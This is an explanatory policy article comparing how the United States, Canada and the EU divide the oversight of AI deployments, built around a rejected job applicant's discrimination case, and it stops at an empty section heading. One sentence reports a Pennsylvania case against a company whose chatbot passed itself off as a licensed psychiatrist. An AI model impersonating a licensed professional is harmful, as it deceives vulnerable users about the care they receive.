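# Which level of government has the capacity to oversee AI deployments: the United States, Canada and the European Union compared

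## What it takes to oversee an AI system, and who has the legal power

Artificial intelligence systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. Governments supervise these uses through public bodies that take complaints, investigate companies and impose penalties. In the United States, Canada and the European Union, two levels of government share this work. The central level is the federal government in the United States and Canada, and the EU's own institutions in the European Union. The constituent governments below it are the US states, the Canadian provinces and the EU's member states.

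Deployment means using an AI system on real people or tasks, as distinct from building or training it. An employer that uses AI software to sort job applications is a deployer. The company that built the software or put it on the market is the developer, which EU law calls the provider.

The legal power to oversee AI deployments and the means to use it often belong to different offices, so there is no single answer to which level of government is better equipped. A government may have a statute against a harmful use of AI but no staff who can test the software, or it may employ the right specialists but have no law that lets them demand a company's records.

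Oversight capacity is a regulator's practical ability to find, investigate, prove and correct a harmful or unlawful use of AI. It has six parts:

- legal authority: the power to demand answers, order changes and impose penalties;
- money: a budget that lasts as long as the cases do;
- staff: enough people to read complaints and carry investigations through;
- technical expertise: people who can examine a model, its data and its results;
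- access to information: a way to learn that a system is in use and to see how it behaves;
- willingness to act: leaders who choose to use the powers they have.

An enforcement case needs all six, so the scarcest one sets the limit. An office that cannot obtain a company's data gains little from ten more lawyers. Money can make up for some shortages, since an office can use it to hire staff within a year or two and to contract outside experts sooner. A July 2026 EU regulation amending the AI Act allowed the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for AI, to appoint outside experts and auditors and to recover its costs from companies that break the rules. But only a legislature can grant a legal power, and granting one does not fund its use. The same regulation promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget procedure. Prabhakar, R S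 and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out its commitments at all.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies online for a warehouse job, is rejected within minutes and suspects that a screening tool marked her down because of her sex. Seven things have to happen before a public authority can correct the problem.

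| Step | Parts of capacity it uses |
|---|---|
| Learning that the employer used a tool | Access to information, backed by a legal duty to tell applicants |
| Taking the complaint | Staff; willingness to open a file |
| Obtaining records | Legal authority; access to information |
| Testing the tool | Technical expertise; money |
| Proving a breach | Staff, chiefly lawyers; technical expertise; legal authority |
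| Imposing a remedy | Legal authority; willingness to act |
| Checking that the remedy holds | Money and staff over several years; technical expertise; continued access |

A job applicant sees the rejection but not the software behind it, so the process may never start unless the employer has to tell her about the software. Quebec's private-sector privacy act requires companies to be open about automated decisions and able to explain them. It was the first Canadian law to regulate such decisions, according to The Global Legal Post's *Canada* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires deployers to tell people when such a system helps to decide about them. The Act was already law when EU legislators postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set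 up their authorities.

If she does find out, she needs an office that will take her complaint. In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market and can fine companies. In the United States, she would go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Her difficulty there is that employers rarely set out to exclude women with a screening tool, so the claim is usually one of disparate impact. An Associated Press story reposted by the law firm Cohen Milstein explains disparate impact as a policy that looks fair but puts unnecessary barriers in the way of certain groups.

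The EEOC has stopped investigating claims that rest on disparate impact alone. In a memo of 15 September 2025, it told its field offices to close all such charges by the end of that month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that workers would receive letters permitting them to sue within 90 days. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination, still covers AI hiring tools, according to the National Law Review. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) confirms that workers can still use this theory to prove discrimination in court. The agency's legal authority has not changed, but it has stopped using that authority for these claims on the president's orders. One worker, a former Amazon delivery driver, has sued the EEOC, arguing that Title VII obliges it to investigate. The law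 firm Seyfarth Shaw doubts that a single plaintiff will change the agency's priorities.

Records are harder to obtain for an AI system than for an ordinary hiring policy because they are usually split between two companies. The employer has the applications and outcomes, while the developer has the model, the training data and the history of which version ran when. According to a 2024 list of member states' duties hosted by the Future of Life Institute, market surveillance authorities in the EU can request documentation and training data, as well as source code when they need it to check whether a high-risk system conforms to the rules. Since July 2026, national equality bodies, which handle discrimination, can also obtain the AI Act file on a system through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the developer or employer if necessary.

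American regulators have relied on record-keeping rules, and the federal ones are in doubt. Guidelines from 1978 require employers to keep enough records to assess the effect of their selection procedures. The American Society of Employers' *What's New at the EEOC* reports that the EEOC intends to rescind both the guidelines and the record-keeping requirements. The federal rulemaking agenda projected a final decision on part of this for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. On 21 July 2026 the commissioners also voted 2 to 1 to propose ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. According to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*, the majority argued that the reports burden employers, are unnecessary for enforcement and may be unconstitutional. Colorado has passed a law that continues the same reporting if the federal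 requirement ends, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. That helps investigators in Colorado, but if employers elsewhere stop keeping records, a later change in federal policy will not recover the missing ones.

Once the records are available, comparing pass rates is easy. If the tool passed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 900 women, the pass rates are 30% and 20%, so women passed at two-thirds of the men's rate. The 1978 guidelines generally treat anything under four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. It takes a statistician, and often the chance to run the tool on test applications, to find out which features of an application drove the gap and whether it remains when similar candidates are compared fairly. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC has eliminated the roles of many of its in-house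 statisticians and labour economists, on whom such cases depend. In the EU, when documents alone cannot settle whether a high-risk system has violated fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must organise a technical test if the equality body requests one.

A gap in pass rates is only evidence, and the employer can reply that the procedure is related to the job and that the business needs it. The dispute is then about whether the tool predicts good work. How much a complainant must prove depends heavily on which law she can use. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged the scoring tools that the prison service used to assess prisoners' risk. The Supreme Court of Canada found that he had not established a violation of his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, but that the service had breached its statutory duty to make sure its tools were as accurate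 as possible.

If the federal agency does not act, an American job applicant must pay for all of this herself or find a lawyer who will. Seyfarth Shaw, which analyses these cases for employers, says private lawyers could sue but doubts they will, because they have avoided large hiring cases in the past over the cost and the difficulty of identifying victims. Identifying them is hard because most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down.

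A remedy can be compensation for the applicant, a change to the tool, or a fine. Regulators can also settle. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may accept a company's commitments and make them binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case and charge a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. But someone has to notice the breach first. A developer may update its model a month after the settlement, and the pass rates may shift again. Checking for this takes the same expertise and access as the original test, in later years when the case is no longer in the news and the budget may have been moved to other work.

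### The United States: parallel powers until Congress says otherwise

In the United States, federal and state governments can act on the same hiring tool at the same time, and neither needs the other's permission. Federal agencies enforce federal law. The state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, usually enforces the state's consumer protection law and often its AI law.

The exception is pre-emption, in which a central law displaces the laws of constituent governments on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes two forms. Pre-emption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains language that displaces state law, and implied when courts infer from a statute without such language that Congress intended to displace state law.

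For AI, neither has happened on any scale. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main federal attempts to limit state AI laws in the year to 29 November 2026, none of them a statute. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House issued a framework with recommendations to Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

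The FTC bases its argument on its power over deceptive business conduct. It argues that a company may deceive its customers if it distorts its model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that Colorado appeared to be pushing companies to do this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Under the doctrine as Adkins and Pepper describe it, pre-emption depends on whether Congress meant a general ban on deception to displace state rules against algorithmic discrimination. Only a court can settle that, and an agency's policy statement does not bind a court. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised a week after the order.

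Federal pressure can still weaken other parts of a state's capacity. A threat to withhold a grant puts its money at risk, and a lawsuit may make it less willing to act. Colorado rewrote its 2024 act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought. The new version relies on notice, and EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. If EPIC is right, the act will do more to inform Colorado applicants about a screening tool than to show whether the tool is fair.

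Congress could still change this division of power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic representative, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for deployers, so they could still regulate an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. In November 2026 the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective. The bill has not become law.

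### Canada: powers split by the constitution

Canada's constitution divides powers by subject and does not list AI among them. The provinces legislate on property and civil rights and on local matters, which covers most contracts and employment. The federal government legislates on trade and commerce and on criminal law. Either level can regulate AI under its own powers, and The Global Legal Post observes that effective policy often requires the two to coordinate.

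In Canada, privacy law is split between the federal government and the provinces. A federal statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, covers private business by default. If Ottawa judges a province's own act "substantially similar", that act replaces the federal one for private business within the province, as in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. This is close to the reverse of American pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Each act has its own data protection authority to enforce it, which Canadians usually call a privacy commissioner. The commissioners can work together, as they did in a joint investigation of TikTok's handling of personal information.

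In Canada, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds only the state, so the rejected applicant must rely on human rights and privacy statutes against a private employer. Both levels of government enact these statutes, which vary considerably between jurisdictions. The federal government has tried to legislate more broadly, but its proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended in early 2025. Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would regulate automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or materially influences decisions about people. It would also create a federal commission with the power to impose large penalties.

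### The European Union: one law, two sets of enforcers

The EU has a single AI Act but splits its enforcement. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the Commission, through the AI Office, has sole authority over general-purpose models, the adaptable models on which developers build chatbots and many other products. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid and cites researchers who worry that its largely decentralised design will lead to uneven enforcement. Within this scheme, an EU member state holds the place of an American state or a Canadian province, although it is a nation with its own courts and treasury.

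The July 2026 amendments moved some oversight power from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The Office now has exclusive power over providers whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models, and over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that law enforcement bodies provide. Deployers stay under national authorities unless they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group.

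Which regulator oversees a tool that screens job applicants depends on who built it, and an applicant is unlikely to know that. If a small software firm built the tool on another company's model, the applicant's national authority supervises both the firm and the employer. If the model's developer sells the tool itself, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises only the employer, so one rejection may involve two regulators. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the developer, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Member states may also pass laws on employers' use of AI that favour workers more than the Act does. The Act therefore sets a minimum, much as Trahan's proposal would in the United States.

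### Counting staff, fines and cases

Comparisons between these authorities usually rest on headcounts, fines and case numbers, because those are what governments publish. All three can mislead.

A headcount combines people who do different work. An agency with forty lawyers and no engineers can write an excellent demand for records but may be unable to understand what it receives. The EEOC could replace every statistician it has lost with an attorney and report the same total. Job titles are no more reliable, since sources define AI occupations differently, as Prabhakar and colleagues found. Governments usually count staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full-time for a year. Ten officials who each spend a tenth of their week on AI therefore count as one, though together they may be less useful than a single specialist.

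Fines measure enforcement activity rather than its results. A large fine may come from one company's misconduct, and companies may change their conduct without paying anything, as they would under a binding commitment to the AI Office. The number of closed cases is an even worse measure. In September 2025 the EEOC closed its whole category of disparate-impact charges in about two weeks, which would make that month look productive in a table of completed cases.

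A low number of cases may mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. The earlier steps of the applicant's case can help show which is true. Few penalties are a good sign where employers must tell applicants about screening tools, complaints arrive, and an authority tests the systems and finds little wrong. But a low count is very little evidence of how the tools behave if applicants never hear about them.

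## The case for oversight by the central government

The case for central oversight starts with a shortage of specialists who can assess what an advanced AI model can do. AI companies pay these specialists far more than governments do. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 a year. The top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. If the federal government struggles to hire at that salary, fifty state governments competing for the same specialists will probably do worse.

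### Scarce specialists and the cost of testing

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, say the most advanced AI systems are the same in every state. Their joint article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), describes these systems as "built in one state and used in all 50". A test result from one state therefore holds in the others.

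Most of the cost of testing a model is fixed. Suppose a thorough examination takes 20 specialists a full year, at $400,000 each. One national laboratory could do it for $8 million. Fifty states working separately would need 1,000 specialists and spend $400 million to learn much the same thing.

The argument is weaker for deployments. An employer that screens job applicants with AI chooses the questions, sets the pass mark and decides whether anyone reviews the rejections. Two employers can run the same model and end up with different gaps between men and women, so someone has to test each of them. Still, a central laboratory could make those tests cheaper by sharing its methods and the faults it has found. Marcelin explains that the EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement, in which experts chosen by the Commission advise national authorities that ask for help.

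A more awkward objection is that Washington does not have the specialists either. The America First Policy Institute wants the federal government to do this work but calls it currently "structurally unable" to. The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the best technical staff in Washington, but CAISI has only about $15 million this year, and no company is legally required to act on its findings.

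Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the shortage is a reason to start building expertise now. He expects that AI may create grave national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government would have to deal with them, and it cannot assemble the expertise in a few months. Bullock also says the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than the states. That is plausible for lawyers, budgets and experience of writing detailed rules, but for AI specialists it is a prediction that Congress will fund them.

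Bullock's best evidence for federal oversight concerns the power to write rules. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards, but the law gives no state agency explicit power to define them. Since companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency with rule-making power could set minimum requirements and withdraw licences. States can grant such powers too, and New York has given some to its financial services department. Bullock doubts, however, that the department could use them on Californian companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

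### Secret intelligence and export controls

The central government already holds some of the relevant powers. The America First Policy Institute argues that only federal agencies can assess AI systems for military and intelligence purposes, examine foreign models and coordinate classified threat assessments. Only the federal government can impose export controls, and on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used them to forbid the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to Bullock, this in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

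The same episode can also be used against the case for central oversight. Bullock describes a government that was caught by surprise, used powers of doubtful legality and gave the company no due process. Washington also had at least some of the relevant expertise, but seems to have made little use of it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision.

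Supporters of legislation reply that a statute would supply the missing procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding, and the company could go to court.

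None of this helps much with ordinary deployments. An investigator who suspects that a hiring tool discriminates by sex needs the employer's records and a statistician, not secret intelligence.

### Do differing state rules add protection?

Industry's main argument is that differing state rules burden companies without making anyone safer. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" burdens start-ups most. It adds that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate beyond the state's borders.

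The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Some $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and includes very little of what companies spend on complying with conflicting rules.

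State laws on frontier models are also becoming more alike. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she said it built on California's and created "a unified benchmark", according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Bullock finds the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the modest state bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most demanding ones failed.

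Industry can answer that states don't have to copy each other's laws. CSIS notes continuing disagreement over definitions and scope, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked for a veto. But differences between state laws have also been useful to Congress. Bullock observes that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, takes some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's statute.

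### A light national standard or a strong federal regulator

People who accept most of these premises disagree about what to do with state law. In its order, the White House calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws. It tells federal agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws, and asks the federal communications regulator to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The order would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. It does not create a body to examine AI systems.

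The Great American AI Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan, would have displaced state law too, but it offered a good deal more federal oversight in return. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay experts above the normal scale, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They would have kept their laws on deployment and their general laws, such as those on civil rights and employment. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly sets national rules for developers and leaves the regulation of uses to the states.

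No existing pre-emption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so the boundary is less clear than it looks, and Bullock could not predict how far courts would take it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace the three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the bill would turn those three into national standards. But it also listed a Californian duty to watermark AI-generated content, which voluntary federal standards would partly replace. The public would lose some legal protection as a result.

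Other members of Congress want a powerful federal regulator and would let stricter state laws stand. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act with a Republican and another Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for the same thing in a September letter with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others.

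*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills had been proposed by 4 December 2026 to create a new regulator in the US Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Federal oversight | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | No new regulator | Lawsuits and funding conditions against "onerous" laws |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | No state laws specifically on model development for three years |
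| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it in November 2026 | Outside evaluators; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
| Schiff's MONITOR Act | Approval required before a model's release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards | Stronger laws survive |

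Supporters of the last three bills have in effect given up the argument about differing state rules, because a federal minimum does not create a single rulebook. They can still cite scarce expertise, shared testing costs and national security, because those arguments, unlike the one for a single rulebook, do not require states to repeal any laws.

### Displacing state law before a federal regulator exists

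The most serious objection to pre-emption is that Congress can displace a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but a working federal regulator takes years to build. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about the Great American AI Act, which relied on test methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Until a federal regulator is working, pre-emption would remove the states' oversight capacity without replacing it.

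The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how long the gap might be. The regulator would have had 180 days to write the rules for licensing outside assessors. The largest developers could then have waited up to a year after the first licence before hiring one (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Even if the regulator met its deadline and issued a licence the same day, assessment might not have started for about 18 months. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* predicted that the market for assessors would take years to set up, while the bill would displace state laws immediately and, unlike the June draft, permanently.

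One reasonable reply is that the states had little outside checking to lose, since Illinois's audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July 2026. Another is that state attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties. Trahan's office presented this in June as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July bill kept the idea but required a state's case to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. A weak federal suit could therefore have delayed a stronger state case.

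These replies do not support the White House order, because it seeks to stop states from enforcing their laws "until such a national standard exists" and puts no regulator in their place. Congress is not close to passing that standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act would also be slow, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but state laws would stay in force in the meantime.

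### Brussels takes over part of the supervision

The EU already had a single AI law, so its argument for further centralisation has been about who should enforce it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The stated aim was to reduce fragmentation. The fixed-cost argument applies well to this proposal where one company builds both the system and its model, because the AI Office already supervised the model and a national authority would have had to learn about it from scratch.

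Delays in the member states strengthened the case for oversight by the Commission. The states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but Marcelin found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

EU legislators adopted the transfer in July 2026 but left most deployers under national authorities. The EU avoided the worst of the American timing problem because the AI Office already existed and the law stayed in force throughout. The EU may still lack capacity, because the AI Office gained exclusive responsibilities without a fixed budget for them. A national authority that thinks the Office is too slow cannot take over the case.

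### Ottawa's failed framework

Canada's federal government first tried to establish a national framework through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have set common requirements for designing, developing and using AI systems. The government relied on its power over international and interprovincial trade, reasoning that AI systems cross provincial borders and that companies need consistent rules.

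The bill left much of its content to later regulations, including, at first, which "high-impact" systems it would cover. It also placed the new AI commissioner inside the ministry responsible for promoting industry, and critics doubted that the commissioner could be independent. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, while a committee was still working on it. The federal government has since introduced a narrower bill, C-36.

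After two and a half years, Canada's federal government had neither a statute nor a regulator for AI, while Quebec's rules on automated decisions were already in force. If Ottawa had suspended provincial law in 2022 to make way for a national framework, applicants in Quebec would have lost protection. Ottawa did not propose such a suspension, so its failure is evidence against waiting for the federal government to act, but little evidence of how well a federal commissioner would have done the job.

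### Evidence that would strengthen or weaken the case

How far the fixed-cost argument extends depends on what investigators find is causing the harm. If they keep tracing unfair rejections to faults in a shared model, one central test could prevent thousands of them. But a national laboratory's tests will miss the cause if it is usually an employer's settings or pass mark.

The argument from scarce expertise would be stronger if CAISI or the AI Office filled its specialist posts once it could pay more, and if companies then changed their models because of what those specialists found. It would be weaker if state offices won technically difficult cases with a few hired experts. A list of state requirements that no company can meet at the same time would support the patchwork argument better than any count of bills.

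The case for pre-emption also requires evidence that federal agencies are willing to use their powers. Each time an agency stops using a power it still holds, as the EEOC has with disparate-impact claims, the case for displacing state law weakens, because a state that has lost its own statute cannot take up the complaints that federal agencies decline.

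## The case for oversight by states, provinces and member states

New Jersey can still take up disparate impact complaints under its own statute. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, and the EEOC later dropped such cases. In December New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules confirming that the state's Law Against Discrimination prohibits disparate impact, as Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) report in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*. The rules' examples include online application tools and facial analysis software, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025). DCI Consulting's *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (2026) adds that employers are responsible even for tools a vendor supplies. A rejected applicant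 in New Jersey can therefore complain about the employer without finding out who built the software.

The state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, presented the rules as a response to the federal government. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025) quotes him as saying "it's more important than ever that states take action". But the rules build on guidance from January 2025, before the federal order, so they were not merely a reaction.

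Supporters of oversight by states, provinces and member states argue that AI deployments cause harm locally, in sectors that these governments already police under laws that apply to AI. They add that US state legislatures act faster than Congress, and that a second enforcer protects the public when the first stops enforcing the law.

### Local harms and the offices that already police them

When an AI system turns down a job applicant, a tenant or a benefit claimant, the effect is local, and the decision often falls in a sector that the state already supervises. American states license doctors and insurers, set rules for schools and pay unemployment benefits. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general asked for injunctions against an AI company whose chatbot had passed itself off as a licensed psychiatrist, according to Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026). The case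 did not need an AI statute because it rests on the state's Medical Practice Act, under which Pennsylvania already decided who may practise medicine.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents the legislatures of all 50 states, relies on this kind of experience. A draft directive in its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026), prepared for its July summit, describes states as "well positioned to assess risk in context" in employment, housing, education, healthcare and elections.

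States also deploy AI themselves. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds they use it most often in social policy and healthcare. This gives officials some practical knowledge of these systems, but it also means a state may have to investigate its own agencies.

California has done a poor job of identifying the high-risk automated decision systems in its own agencies. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list them all. The department polled officials in two rounds of emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, easily found counterexamples, including software that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud.

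### Do states need new AI laws?

State attorneys general can act against AI companies without waiting for AI legislation. Benesch lists the general laws they can use, which cover deceptive business practices, discrimination, privacy and biometric data. Attorneys general can also demand documents and testimony before filing suit. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas used the state's deceptive practices act to investigate a healthcare company's claims about its generative AI product. Connecticut and Massachusetts have issued guidance confirming that their existing laws apply to AI.

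Supporters of state oversight disagree about how much a new AI statute adds. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) reports that New Jersey's officials stressed that their rules "do not create additional liability". On that view, an employer using a discriminatory screening tool was already breaking the law, and the rules only clarified this.

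Other attorneys general put more weight on new legislation. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, the National Association of Attorneys General's summary of their November 2025 letter to Congress, lists state laws against deepfakes and algorithmic rent-setting, and laws that require companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI. It adds that twenty states have comprehensive privacy laws. Most of these let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks.

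Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to pre-empt state laws like the AI act his own state passed in 2024, according to Thierer, a critic of state AI laws, in testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. Thierer says Polis did so because the act would "create a complex compliance regime".

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws also rely on existing law. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the public would still be protected under a moratorium because states could enforce their general consumer laws. States would lose little if those laws really covered everything.

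A general ban on discrimination usually does not require an employer to tell applicants that software screened them. The best argument for new statutes is therefore that they can require notice and record-keeping, which make existing bans easier to enforce.

### Fast legislation and slow enforcement

Siegel Singh explains that states can adapt more quickly than Congress because they have shorter legislative cycles and can test rules in pilot programmes or add sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, counted AI bills in all 50 states in 2025 and about 100 measures adopted in 38 of them. The trade group CCIA put the year's total at 131, so the number depends on how an AI law is defined. Congress, by contrast, has still not passed a general AI statute.

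A state can pass a law quickly and still be unable to enforce it. Siegel Singh warns that states often pass well-meant laws and then leave them to agencies without the expertise, staff or money to carry them out. California's inventory is one example. Legislators seem to know about the problem, since the NCSL draft calls for Congress to give state and local enforcers money, data and technical help.

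Colorado's experience can support arguments for or against state oversight. The legislature passed its AI act in 2024, voted to delay it in 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. Defenders of state oversight can say that legislators corrected a flawed law without waiting for Congress. But two years after the first vote, job applicants in Colorado still did not have the act's protections.

### A second enforcer

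The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes Rubenstein, a law professor who wrote *Federalism & Algorithms*, as arguing that America's decentralised system is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. A company that has won over one federal agency would still have to deal with dozens of state offices.

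How much a second enforcer might add depends on whether it fails on the same tools as the first. Suppose a federal agency and a state office each overlook or decline to pursue half of all unlawful screening tools. If their failures are independent, only a quarter of the tools go unaddressed. If both fail on the same tools, half still go unaddressed and the second office adds nothing.

Federal and state offices are less likely to fail at the same time for political reasons than for technical ones. Many state attorneys general are elected, and Benesch argues that this pushes them to act on AI problems that voters care about. A president's decision to drop a class of cases does not bind them. However, both federal and state offices may be unable to hire a statistician or obtain the developer's data. Redundancy is therefore a good argument for state oversight when a capable federal agency has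 stopped pursuing cases, as the EEOC has with disparate impact, but a much weaker one when no public office knows how to test the tool.

A state office also protects mainly its own residents, and the most active offices are not typical. According to DCI Consulting, New Jersey is one of only four states that have codified disparate-impact protections during the federal retreat. Courts in some other states may recognise disparate-impact claims, so more than four states probably offer protection. But an applicant in a state that does not recognise these claims cannot take one to a state regulator and may have to sue at her own expense.

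Defenders of state oversight can reply that attorneys general often work together. In multistate coalitions, they share information and negotiate as a group, and Benesch notes that their settlements may require a company to change its practices nationwide. An applicant in a state with a passive attorney general could then benefit from a case that other states brought.

### What state officials have asked of Congress

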